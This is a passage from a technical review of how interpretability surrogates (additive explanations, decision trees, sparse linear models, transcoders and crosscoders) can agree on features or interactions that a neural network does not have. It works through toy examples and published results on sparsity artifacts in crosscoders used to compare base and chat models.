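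Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) observed both outcomes in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. They trained a network on a synthetic function whose inputs were uniform between $-1$ and $1$ and whose interaction terms included $x_1x_2$ and $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$. The product $x_1x_2$ averages to zero over $x_1$, and it did not appear in the additive explanation's curve for $x_2$. The other term averages to $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ over $x_3$, and this appeared as a sharp peak at zero in the curve for $x_4$.

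A user would naturally read that peak as an effect of $x_4$ alone. Raising $x_4$ from 0 to 1 lowers the averaged term by 0.67. The same change lowers the original term by 0.99 when $x_3$ is 0.1, but by only 0.19 when $x_3$ is 0.9. The curve is correct as an average but far off for many individual cases.

Tan and colleagues built their additive surrogates in two ways, from splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomials) and from bagged, boosted trees. On the synthetic function, both had a root-mean-square error of 0.35 relative to the network. On a version of the function without interactions, the errors were 0.07 and 0.08. The two kinds were also almost equally faithful on five real data sets. For a network that predicts bicycle rentals, both had an error of 0.92, and for one that scores loans, the errors were 1.71 with splines and 1.74 with trees.

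This agreement shows that the curves depend little on whether the analyst builds them from smooth pieces or steps. It is not evidence against interactions, because each tree in these surrogates uses only one input, so their sum is additive. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, found similar agreement among additive models trained directly on data. Methods as different as boosted one-split trees and neural networks with restricted connections produced much the same curves when they converged.

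Sometimes an average hides differences between cases. Tan and colleagues expected the network's output on a data set of credit applications to fall as the time since an applicant last opened an account increased. Both additive surrogates showed it rising instead, as did three other methods that produce one curve per input. The team then changed that input in every record and found that the output rose for 70% of applicants. All five methods were right about the majority, but none could have shown that the other 30% were different.

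SHAP values hide interactions in another way. For any one case, they add up to the network's output (relative to its average) whether or not the network has interactions, so checking the sum can't show whether it has any. Averaging the values into one curve per input loses information about interactions. For bicycle rentals, predictions from the individual SHAP values had an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's own. After Tan and colleagues averaged the values, the error was 1.02.

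Additive surrogates can also be hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a revised version of the work, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) doubled the recorded rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. The additive surrogate showed a bump at those temperatures and another in the curve for the "feels like" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature. They concluded that additive explanations spread effects across correlated inputs. However, the experiment does not show whether the surrogate or the retrained network spread the effect, since the network could have used either temperature.

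The revised paper also reports that trees and other explanations that model interactions tend to be more accurate than additive explanations, which leave interactions out. In a user study, however, machine learning practitioners made better use of the additive explanations.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) provide evidence on how often this matters in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*. Their method, iBreakDown, adds interactions to an explanation when it detects them. They applied it to 50 cases from each of 28 data sets, with four models per data set, which gave 5,600 explanations. They report that about 71% contained interactions, but the counts in their tables give 2,036, or 36%. The models were tree ensembles rather than neural networks. Among the random forests alone, the share was 51%.

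Even those counts include false positives. One of the four models was additive by construction, yet iBreakDown reported interactions in 205 of the 1,400 explanations for that model, which Gosiewska and Biecek attribute to correlations in the data. The benchmark supports the claim that interactions are common in ordinary tabular models, but it gives no precise rate for them and no estimate for neural networks.

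In their *Titanic* example, a random forest gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. One way to explain this prediction is to fix his characteristics one after another and record how the average prediction changes. If class comes before age, second class lowers the average by 7 percentage points and being two raises it by 81. If age comes first, being two adds 27 points and second class adds 48. The total is the same in both orders, apart from rounding, but the effect of class changes sign because it depends on age.

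Here the disagreement between two additive explanations reveals the interaction. Disagreement can also have other causes. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, lists both interactions and differences in how methods alter correlated inputs as causes of disagreement.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five additive methods on 2,000 synthetic formulas for which they knew the right answer. When inputs interacted, a method only had to get the sum of their contributions right. Even with this lenient scoring, errors grew with the number of interactions and the number of inputs in each. SHAP did best overall. On real data, they ranked the methods by how well each predicted the model's output and by how faithful its contributions were. The correlation between the two rankings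 ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the data set and model, so how well a method predicts the output is an unreliable guide to the quality of its additive explanation.

An additive model that predicts the data well is not good evidence that a network is additive. Di Cecco trained networks on Californian house prices with a penalty on interactions. A mild penalty removed 91% of the interaction, by his measure, and increased the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of it increased the error to 0.470. Ordinary training had therefore produced a lot of interaction that barely improved accuracy. An analyst who judged by accuracy on the data might conclude that the network had little interaction.

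An additive surrogate can reveal interactions if it is fitted to something other than the network's output. *SAILS* (2026) fits additive surrogates to the local effects of one input, which are the changes in output when that input moves slightly. For $x_1^3 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, the local effect of $x_1$ is $3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$. If we hold $x_1$ fixed, this effect varies only through $0.5x_2$, which comes from the interaction. The surrogate is still additive, but its form no longer rules out interactions between $x_1$ and the other inputs.

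### Axis-aligned trees

A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf and can change only at a threshold, so a tree surrogate has flat regions and sudden jumps whatever the network's shape. The user sees rules such as "income below 40,000", which look like cut-offs in the network even if its output rises smoothly with income. The number of leaves also limits how many inputs the tree can use. A tree with eight leaves has seven splits, so if the network has 50 inputs, the tree must ignore at least 43 of them.

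Small trees can also introduce an interaction that the network doesn't have. Suppose the network computes $f = x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, and the surrogates are all trees with at most three leaves. The errors can be calculated from the variance of a uniform variable over an interval of length $w$, which is $w^2/12$.

A tree that uses only $x_1$ does best with three equal strips. Within each strip, $x_1$ still varies over a third of its range and $x_2$ over all of it, so the mean squared error is

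$$\frac{(1/3)^2}{12} + \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.093.$$

Suppose the tree splits on $x_1$ at ½, and then splits the right half on $x_2$ at ½. The error is 0.104 in the left half, where $x_2$ varies freely, and 0.042 in the right half, for an average of 0.073. The tree's output is 0.75 on the left, 1 at the lower right and 1.5 at the upper right. Moving $x_2$ up across its threshold adds 0.5 if $x_1$ is high and nothing if $x_1$ is low.

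If the analyst accepts errors up to 0.08, no one-input tree qualifies. A three-leaf tree that uses both inputs has only two splits, so the input used in the second split affects the output on only one side of the first. Giving both sides of the second split the same output would remove this interaction, but the tree would then have effectively two leaves and an error of at least 0.104. Among trees within the tolerance, the smallest possible jump at the second split is about 0.23. All the near-best trees therefore contain an interaction that the network does not have.

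This consensus on an interaction is fit-selected, because the family also includes one-input trees, which have no interactions. It is also spurious, because a three-leaf tree can't show effects of two inputs without showing an interaction between them. Any network that depends enough on both inputs will therefore produce the same consensus, even if the inputs don't interact in the network.

The trees all show an interaction, but they are evenly divided on its sign. If the second split is in the right half, as above, the effect of $x_2$ is larger when $x_1$ is high. A tree with its second split in the left half has the same error, but the effect is larger when $x_1$ is low.

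| Surrogate of $x_1 + x_2$ | Error | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaves, one input | 0.093 | 0.44 | None |
| Three leaves, both inputs, split at midpoints | 0.073 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Three leaves, both inputs, best thresholds | 0.069 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Four leaves, two-by-two grid | 0.042 | 0.75 | None |

Fidelity is low in this example, so a careful analyst might reject all the three-leaf trees. A four-leaf tree can split both halves on $x_2$, which gives additive outputs of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 and an error of 0.042. At a tolerance of 0.08, the near-best set now contains trees with and without interactions, so the trees no longer all agree.

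A surrogate can have high fidelity and still show an interaction that the network lacks. For example, the network $x_1 + 0.3x_2$ is additive, with each input $+1$ or $-1$ as in the previous section. One of its best three-leaf trees outputs 1.3 or 0.7 when $x_1 = +1$, depending on $x_2$, and $-1$ whenever $x_1 = -1$. This tree has an error of 0.045 and a fidelity score of 0.96. At a tolerance of 0.08, every three-leaf surrogate again shows an interaction.

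The same tree is also a best three-leaf surrogate of $x_1 + 0.3x_1x_2$, which has an interaction. Unlike the linear surrogates of that network, it shows that $x_2$ matters. But because it fits both networks equally well, the analyst cannot use it to determine whether the effect of $x_2$ is constant or changes sign with $x_1$. A tree with four leaves can reproduce either network exactly.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* explains that programs that find provably optimal trees can produce surrogates if the analyst replaces the data labels with the network's outputs. These programs remove errors due to a hasty search, but they would not remove the false interaction, because the three-leaf trees that show it have the best thresholds and are already optimal.

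### Staircases and slanted splits

The trees that researchers extract from networks are often much larger. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a tree with 100 leaves to imitate a neural network that controls a power grid. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, while a random forest of 100 trees, a more expressive surrogate, did so in only 63.3%. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees had about 1,800 leaves each. Nobody can read a tree of that size as a whole, so the paper summarises the trees by how often each input appears in a split. The most frequent input was distance to the nearest target, which appeared in 18% of the splits.

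These counts depend partly on the form of the tree. A tree needs many thresholds to follow an output that changes gradually with distance, but it may need only one for a true cut-off. An input that works like a switch can therefore have a low count even if it decides the outcome.

Slanted boundaries make this worse. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, with both inputs again uniform between 0 and 1. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. If it divides the square into $m$ columns and gives each its own threshold on $x_2$, it mislabels a fraction $1/(4m)$ of the square. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 columns and 50 leaves. The user would find rules such as "if $x_1$ is between 0.40 and 0.44, the output is yes when $x_2$ exceeds 0.58". All 25 thresholds are artifacts of the staircase, and a more accurate tree would have more of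 them.

An oblique tree can split on a weighted combination of inputs, so it represents this network exactly with a single split on whether $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* reports that oblique trees are often much smaller than axis-aligned ones, although each test is more complicated. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) recommends combining at most two inputs per split, because splits on three or more are hard to visualise.

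Searching for oblique splits also takes far more computation. *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (2022) reports that an exhaustive search for one split among $n$ cases with $p$ inputs takes at most $pn$ evaluations for an axis-aligned tree and $2^p\binom{n}{p}$ for an oblique one. With 100 cases and ten inputs, those limits are 1,000 and about 18 quadrillion. Practical programs can search only some of the possible splits, so the tree they find may also depend on how they search.

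The slanted splits of oblique trees remove the staircase, but these trees still have flat regions and jumps, which can create false interactions. For the additive network $x_1 + x_2$, the best tree that makes both its splits on the sum has thresholds at 0.75 and 1.25 and outputs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Its error is 0.026, compared with 0.069 for the best axis-aligned tree with three leaves. But raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the tree's output by 0.5 when $x_1$ is 0.7 and not at all when $x_1$ is 0.5, while the network's output rises by 0.2 in both cases.

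Whether a boundary is slanted or curved depends on the inputs the analyst gives the tree. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) describes networks trained to classify the roots of polynomials from their coefficients. For quadratics $ax^2 + bx + c$, the networks were 99.3% accurate. A decision tree given the ratio $b^2/ac$ was 100% accurate with one threshold near 4, the value theory predicts. In terms of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the same rule is a curved surface, which a tree with only those inputs would have to approximate in steps. Since the researchers supplied the ratio, the tree's success does not show that the networks discovered it.

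Local surrogates have similar limits. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well different surrogates matched networks of increasing depth near an input. Linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. Axis-aligned trees no longer matched the networks well once they had two or three layers, but trees with gradual rather than sudden splits still did. A later section covers whether attributions from trees and linear models agree.

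Another remedy is to put a small model in each leaf instead of a constant. A tree with a linear model in its leaf can reproduce $x_1 + x_2$ without any splits, so the false interaction disappears. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) compared four ways of fitting such trees. Two of them, SLIM and GUIDE, performed strongly in most simulations but were often less stable than the others, and in some settings the size of their trees varied greatly. A split in such a tree suggests that an effect changes from one region to another, either because of an interaction or because the true curve bends in a way the leaf models cannot fit. The trees become hard to read as the number of regions grows.

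## What does a sparsity penalty make surrogates agree on?

The surrogates in the previous section were misleading because of what their forms could not represent. A training objective can also make surrogates agree on something false, even when their family includes a perfect copy of the network. A common cause is a sparsity penalty, which analysts add because a surrogate with few active parts is easier to read.

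### How small effects become zeros

Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weight $w_j$ on input $x_j$, and the inputs are uncorrelated and standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst fits a linear surrogate $g$ with weights $b_j$ by minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

Statisticians call this method the lasso, and they call the sum of absolute weights an L1 penalty. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, each weight has its own separate problem, which is to minimise $\tfrac12(b_j-w_j)^2+\lambda|b_j|$. Take a positive $w_j$. Raising $b_j$ slightly above zero reduces the error term at rate $w_j$ and increases the penalty at rate $\lambda$, so zero is the best choice if $w_j$ is below $\lambda$. If $w_j$ is above $\lambda$, raising $b_j$ pays until it is $\lambda$ short of $w_j$. Negative weights mirror this, so

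$$b_j = \mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,\max(|w_j|-\lambda,\; 0)$$

With true weights of 1.0 and 0.2 and $\lambda = 0.25$, the surrogate's weights are 0.75 and 0, and its fidelity score is 0.90. Every seed gives the same surrogate, as with ordinary linear regression, but here the surrogate shows the second input as unused.

The family includes the network itself, so the linear form does not force this zero. The zero also depends on the network, since a true weight of 0.3 would have become 0.05. The consensus that the second input is unused is therefore good evidence that its weight is at most 0.25, but it can't distinguish a weight of 0.2 from a weight of 0, because both give the same surrogate. An analyst who knows $\lambda$ can report the bound instead of the zero.

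L1 also distorts the weights it keeps. True weights of 1.0 and 0.5 become 0.75 and 0.25, so an input that matters twice as much as another appears to matter three times as much. Other penalties have different effects on the same network:

| Penalty | Weight of 1.0 becomes | Weight of 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Squared weights, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum b_j^2$ with the same $\lambda$ | 0.80 | 0.16 |
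| Fixed charge of 0.03 for each nonzero weight | 1.0 | 0 |

A sparsity penalty is especially likely to remove rare characteristics from a surrogate. Suppose a yes/no input raises the output by 1.0 when it is "yes". If half of all cases are "yes", its standardised weight is 0.5, so the surrogate keeps it when $\lambda$ is 0.25. If only 1% are "yes", the weight is about 0.1 and the surrogate drops it, although the effect on each of those cases is just as large.

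When inputs are correlated, the penalty can favour an input that the network ignores. Suppose a network scores loan applicants by adding two uncorrelated, standardised debts, $x_1 + x_2$. The data also include the total debt, $x_3 = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, to which the network gives no weight. A linear surrogate can match the output exactly by giving each debt a weight of 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$, or by giving the total a weight of $\sqrt2$, at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best surrogate gives the total a weight of 1.16 and both debts a weight of zero. Its fidelity is 0.97, yet all three of its weights are wrong. Changing only the recorded total and running the network again would reveal the mistake, but collecting more data of the same kind would not.

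Weaker correlations shift only part of the credit. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and true weights of 1.0 and 0.1, the surrogate drops the second and gives the first a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.75 if they were uncorrelated.

### Sparse additive models

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms for training additive models on ten classification data sets. The models are fitted to data rather than to a network, but the results show how much the choice of algorithm matters when models of the same form are about equally accurate.

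To measure sparsity, they removed all the curves from each trained model and restored them one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. Their score, feature density, measures how quickly the test error fell. It is near 0 if a few inputs account for nearly all of that drop and near 50 if many inputs contribute. Accuracy in the table is the percentage chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

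| Algorithm | How it builds the curves | Feature density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, taking every input in turn | 20.4 | 86.6 |
| Spline | Smooth curves | 19.3 | 86.5 |
| XGB | One-split trees, each on the most useful input | 18.8 | 86.6 |
| FLAM | Steps, with an L1 penalty on each jump | 17.2 | 86.4 |
| EBM-BF | As EBM, but always on the most useful input | 16.2 | 86.2 |

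The sparsest algorithm, EBM-BF, has no penalty term. It gives each new tree to the input that reduces the error most, so a strong input can absorb the signal of a weaker, correlated one. An analyst who looks only for a sparsity penalty in the training objective would miss this bias toward sparse models.

In records of 6,172 Florida defendants, the EBM curves showed clear effects of race and sex on predicted reoffending, while the EBM-BF curves showed little or none. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model of this kind can hide bias by moving it into correlated inputs. EBM-BF's prediction error was 0.5% higher than EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. Removing race from the EBM had a similar effect, raising error by 0.1% overall and 6.1% for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and EBM-BF did better than EBM for the 11 Native Americans. In census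 data on income, where the groups are somewhat larger, EBM-BF had 5% more error than EBM overall and 19% more for the 271 people whose recorded race was "other".

Some algorithms also missed patterns in the records of intensive-care patients. Doctors often do not measure the blood oxygen of healthier patients, and the dataset uses the average value, 332, in place of the missing measurements. The risk of death therefore drops sharply at 332. EBM and FLAM showed this drop, but the spline smoothed it away and gave wrong risks for patients with nearby values. For blood pressure, the tree-based algorithms (EBM and XGB) showed dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, but FLAM and the spline did not. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at those levels. An L1 penalty on jumps should keep a large drop and remove small ones, which may explain FLAM's results,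 but the study did not test this.

The tree-based algorithms agree on a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, but their agreement is weak evidence that these features are real. When Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a smooth curve, both algorithms still showed the jump and the drop. The dips do make medical sense, so the case for the two features rests mostly on what doctors are known to do.

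Sparsity did not always make a model less accurate about the underlying curves. Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from five kinds of additive model and scored each algorithm from 0 to 100 on how well it recovered the true curves in its worst case. FLAM had the highest average, 54, and EBM-BF averaged 23.

### A feature for a repeated data point

The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can produce a feature that has no counterpart in the network, and can hide something the network uses.

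Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the correct mechanism is known. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat it as preliminary. The target function takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU units per number are enough, because

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the two expected features for each number.

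Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, $p$, which had 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on $p$ and output $p$, and the ordinary features for the first three numbers no longer activated on $p$. The target function doesn't treat $p$ specially, so the extra feature describes the transcoder's training data and not the function.

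The penalty explains why this happens. The correct mechanism needs three active features on $p$, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 3. A single feature that outputs $p$ needs a strength of only $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, the length of $p$. Olah used a version of the L1 penalty that levels off for strong features, so it comes close to counting the active features, and the single feature reduces that count from three to one.

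The extra feature gives the right output on $p$ but wrongly makes each output depend on all three input numbers. In its simplest form, its strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which equals 1 on $p$. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9 and the ordinary features stay off, all three outputs fall to 0.9, while in the target function only the first would fall. Someone who used the transcoder to trace the cause of the second output would wrongly include the first and third numbers.

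Olah finds that forming a feature like this when the network has not memorised the point requires both repetition of the point in the transcoder's training data and an objective that rewards sparse activations. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product, so a weaker penalty could offset more repetition. The same data and penalty push every transcoder towards the same feature, so trying more seeds is unlikely to help. A network that had memorised the point would lead to a similar feature, so finding one in every transcoder does little to show whether the network memorised it.

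Olah argues that this problem is more serious for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. Many descriptions of the same activations can be valid, but a transcoder that computes its output differently from the network is misleading. A transcoder that replaces one layer can only differ from the network in limited ways, because it has to give the right result after every step. A cross-layer transcoder, which the next section discusses, can differ more.

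As a possible remedy, Olah proposes Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the absolute-value function, each output responds only to its own input, whereas the extra feature makes the first three outputs respond to all of the first three inputs. Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the difference between the two tables. Computing them in full would be very expensive for a large network, but the same quantity is an average over random directions $v$:

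$$\lVert J_{\text{network}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{network}}v-J_{\text{transcoder}}v\rVert_2^2$$

when the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each term on the right is cheap to compute. In the toy example, the added penalty removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

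Olah describes two weaknesses of matching the Jacobian. First, a transcoder can do it with features that have large weights but are barely active, which change quickly with the input while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A penalty closer to counting active features reduces the advantage of such features. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a concept spread over ten neurons would leave one large pattern in the Jacobian and nine small ones. The small ones are side effects of the neurons' other roles, and it is not obvious how an analyst would decide where to stop matching.

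### Concepts that seem unique to a chat model

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, trained only to predict text, and training it further on conversations. A crosscoder can compare the two. Each of its features has one activation for a given input but two output vectors, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If the base vector has zero length, the feature's concept seems to be new in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues classified features by the lengths of their two vectors.

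Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this conclusion on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on a middle layer, using an L1 penalty. For feature $j$, with activation $f_j$ and output vectors $d_j$, the penalty is proportional to

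$$f_j\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

They called a feature "chat-only" if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and 3,176 features qualified. A plot of the relative lengths had three clear peaks, for base-only, shared and chat-only features, so the models' features appeared to divide neatly into these groups.

The penalty can produce chat-only features from shared concepts in two ways. One, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, is the same effect as in the linear example, except that the two weights are now the strengths of one concept in the two models. If the strength is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 reduces the vectors' contributions to 0.75 and 0. Even a base-model strength of 0.4 would shrink to 0.15, which is a fifth of 0.75 and so just low enough to count as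 chat-only.

The other way is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in both models. One shared feature adds $1+1=2$ to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate together also add 2 and rebuild the activations equally well, so the objective has the same value for a correct description and a misleading one. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' activations joined end to end would avoid this problem, because its penalty uses the length of the combined vector. The penalty would be $\sqrt2$ for the shared feature and 2 for the separate pair.

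To find out which chat-only features were genuine, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's chat vector and finds the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$ over many inputs:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

A similar calculation gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the score is the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Concepts that are new in the chat model can still score above zero if they overlap with other concepts in the base model.

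Minder and colleagues looked for the cause of a high ratio by repeating the test separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. The concept should appear in the missed part after complete shrinkage, but in the rebuilt part after latent decoupling, because other features have supplied it. They found signs of both, as well as 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

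Of the 3,176 chat-only features, 2,132 had ratios above 0.6, and Minder and colleagues count these as falsely labeled chat-only. That leaves 1,044, or about a third. The standard is lenient, since a concept half as strong in the base model as in the chat model would pass. Most of the 3,176 fail a stricter standard that limits the ratio to 0.2 for the unrebuilt part and 0.5 for the rebuilt part.

### The same error in other crosscoders

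The error also appeared in another team's crosscoder, so it was not due to one team's code. Connor Kissane and others had independently trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, with less than a quarter as many features. When Minder and colleagues applied their test to it, 17.7% of its chat-only features had ratios for the rebuilt part of the activations that fell within the range covering the middle 95% of shared features. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives 18% for Minder's own crosscoder. Signs of complete shrinkage were even stronger in Kissane's crosscoder than in Minder's.

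Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps the $100n$ strongest activations in a batch of $n$ inputs and sets the rest to zero, so an average of 100 features are active per input. This rule does not penalize the length of a vector, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages latent decoupling, because a separate pair counts as two active features and a shared feature counts as one.

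The team made the same comparison for other pairs of models, including a chat model further trained on medicine and a reasoning model further trained by trial and error.

| Model after further training | Apparently new features, L1 | False | Apparently new features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
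| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK could have made fewer errors just by labelling fewer features as new, and in the last two rows it labelled none. Minder and colleagues therefore also compared the 3,176 features in each Gemma crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model. More of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold. Many of the genuine features were easy to interpret, such as those for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences.

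Comparing fidelity would not have shown which crosscoder to trust. When Minder and colleagues used each one to convert base activations into chat activations, each closed 59% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens, where the models differ most, each closed 78%.

The length of a feature's vectors showed how much the feature contributed to chat behaviour with BatchTopK, but not with L1. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half that looked most specific closed less of the gap than the other half, about 29% against 41%.

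These results make the L1 crosscoders a clear case of spurious consensus. Crosscoders from different teams, with different dictionary sizes, all made shared concepts look new, so replication within the family was misleading evidence. Changing the sparsity rule removed nearly all the false labels, even though the models, the layer and the number of active features stayed about the same. If the labels had reflected the chat model, they should have survived that change. The disagreement between the two families shows only that at least one was wrong, but latent scaling checks each feature against the base model's own activations and shows that the L1 crosscoder was wrong.

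### What the replacement favours

Later work, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), also uses BatchTopK to avoid both shrinkage and decoupling. But BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. It reduces the total error by 1.2, so it takes priority over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model and does nothing for the other. When they selected features separately for each model, more features appeared to be chat-only, but decoupling increased and the number of genuinely chat-only features did not.

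An analyst who compared only BatchTopK crosscoders might therefore conclude that two models have more in common than they do. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found many more chat-specific features with two simpler methods: a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model alone, and an autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations. The second method closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

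The bias may matter more when the models are less alike. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a model that uses only some of its parts on each token with one that uses them all. It suggests that the standard crosscoder objective overestimates how much such models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tests the bias on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Every type of crosscoder tested learned those 102 later in training than the shared concepts.

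Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing the reserved features' output vectors for the other model at zero. This recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually produced more false positives. They consider that a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. But the design forces the reserved features to be exclusive, so a crosscoder of this kind would contain exclusive features even if it were used to compare a model with an identical copy.

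For real models, they therefore checked exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They then had a language model judge whether the original and the translation changed the two models' behaviour in the same way. When they compared Llama and Qwen models, the reserved features were harder to translate than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder.

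## How does the design of a feature dictionary shape the circuits and concepts it finds?

A sparsity penalty affects which features a dictionary keeps and how strong they appear. Other design choices, such as which layers a feature can write to and how the encoder selects active features, affect what the features seem to show about the network.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Language models often strengthen the same feature over several consecutive layers. If an analyst trains a separate transcoder for each layer (a per-layer transcoder), that feature appears again at each of these layers, making the circuit (the chain of features that leads to an output) long and repetitive. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the feature once and let it write to all later layers, but this also lets the transcoder bypass steps that the network performs.

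*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, demonstrates this on a network whose mechanism they knew because they set its weights by hand. Its four inputs are each $+1$ or $-1$, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

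The second layer has one:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$ and $f=0$. When both pairs differ, two of the four intermediate values are 1, so $i=1$, but $i=0$ when only one pair differs. The network stores all nine values in separate directions, so the second layer can read the intermediate results without interference from the inputs.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features produced both outputs, using a separate set of output weights for each layer. Four of these features corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and each of the other four detected that the two values in one of the pairs were equal. A per-layer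 transcoder was just as accurate but kept both steps of the computation. Its second-layer encoder used only e, f, g and h, and its second-layer features were active only when the answer was true.

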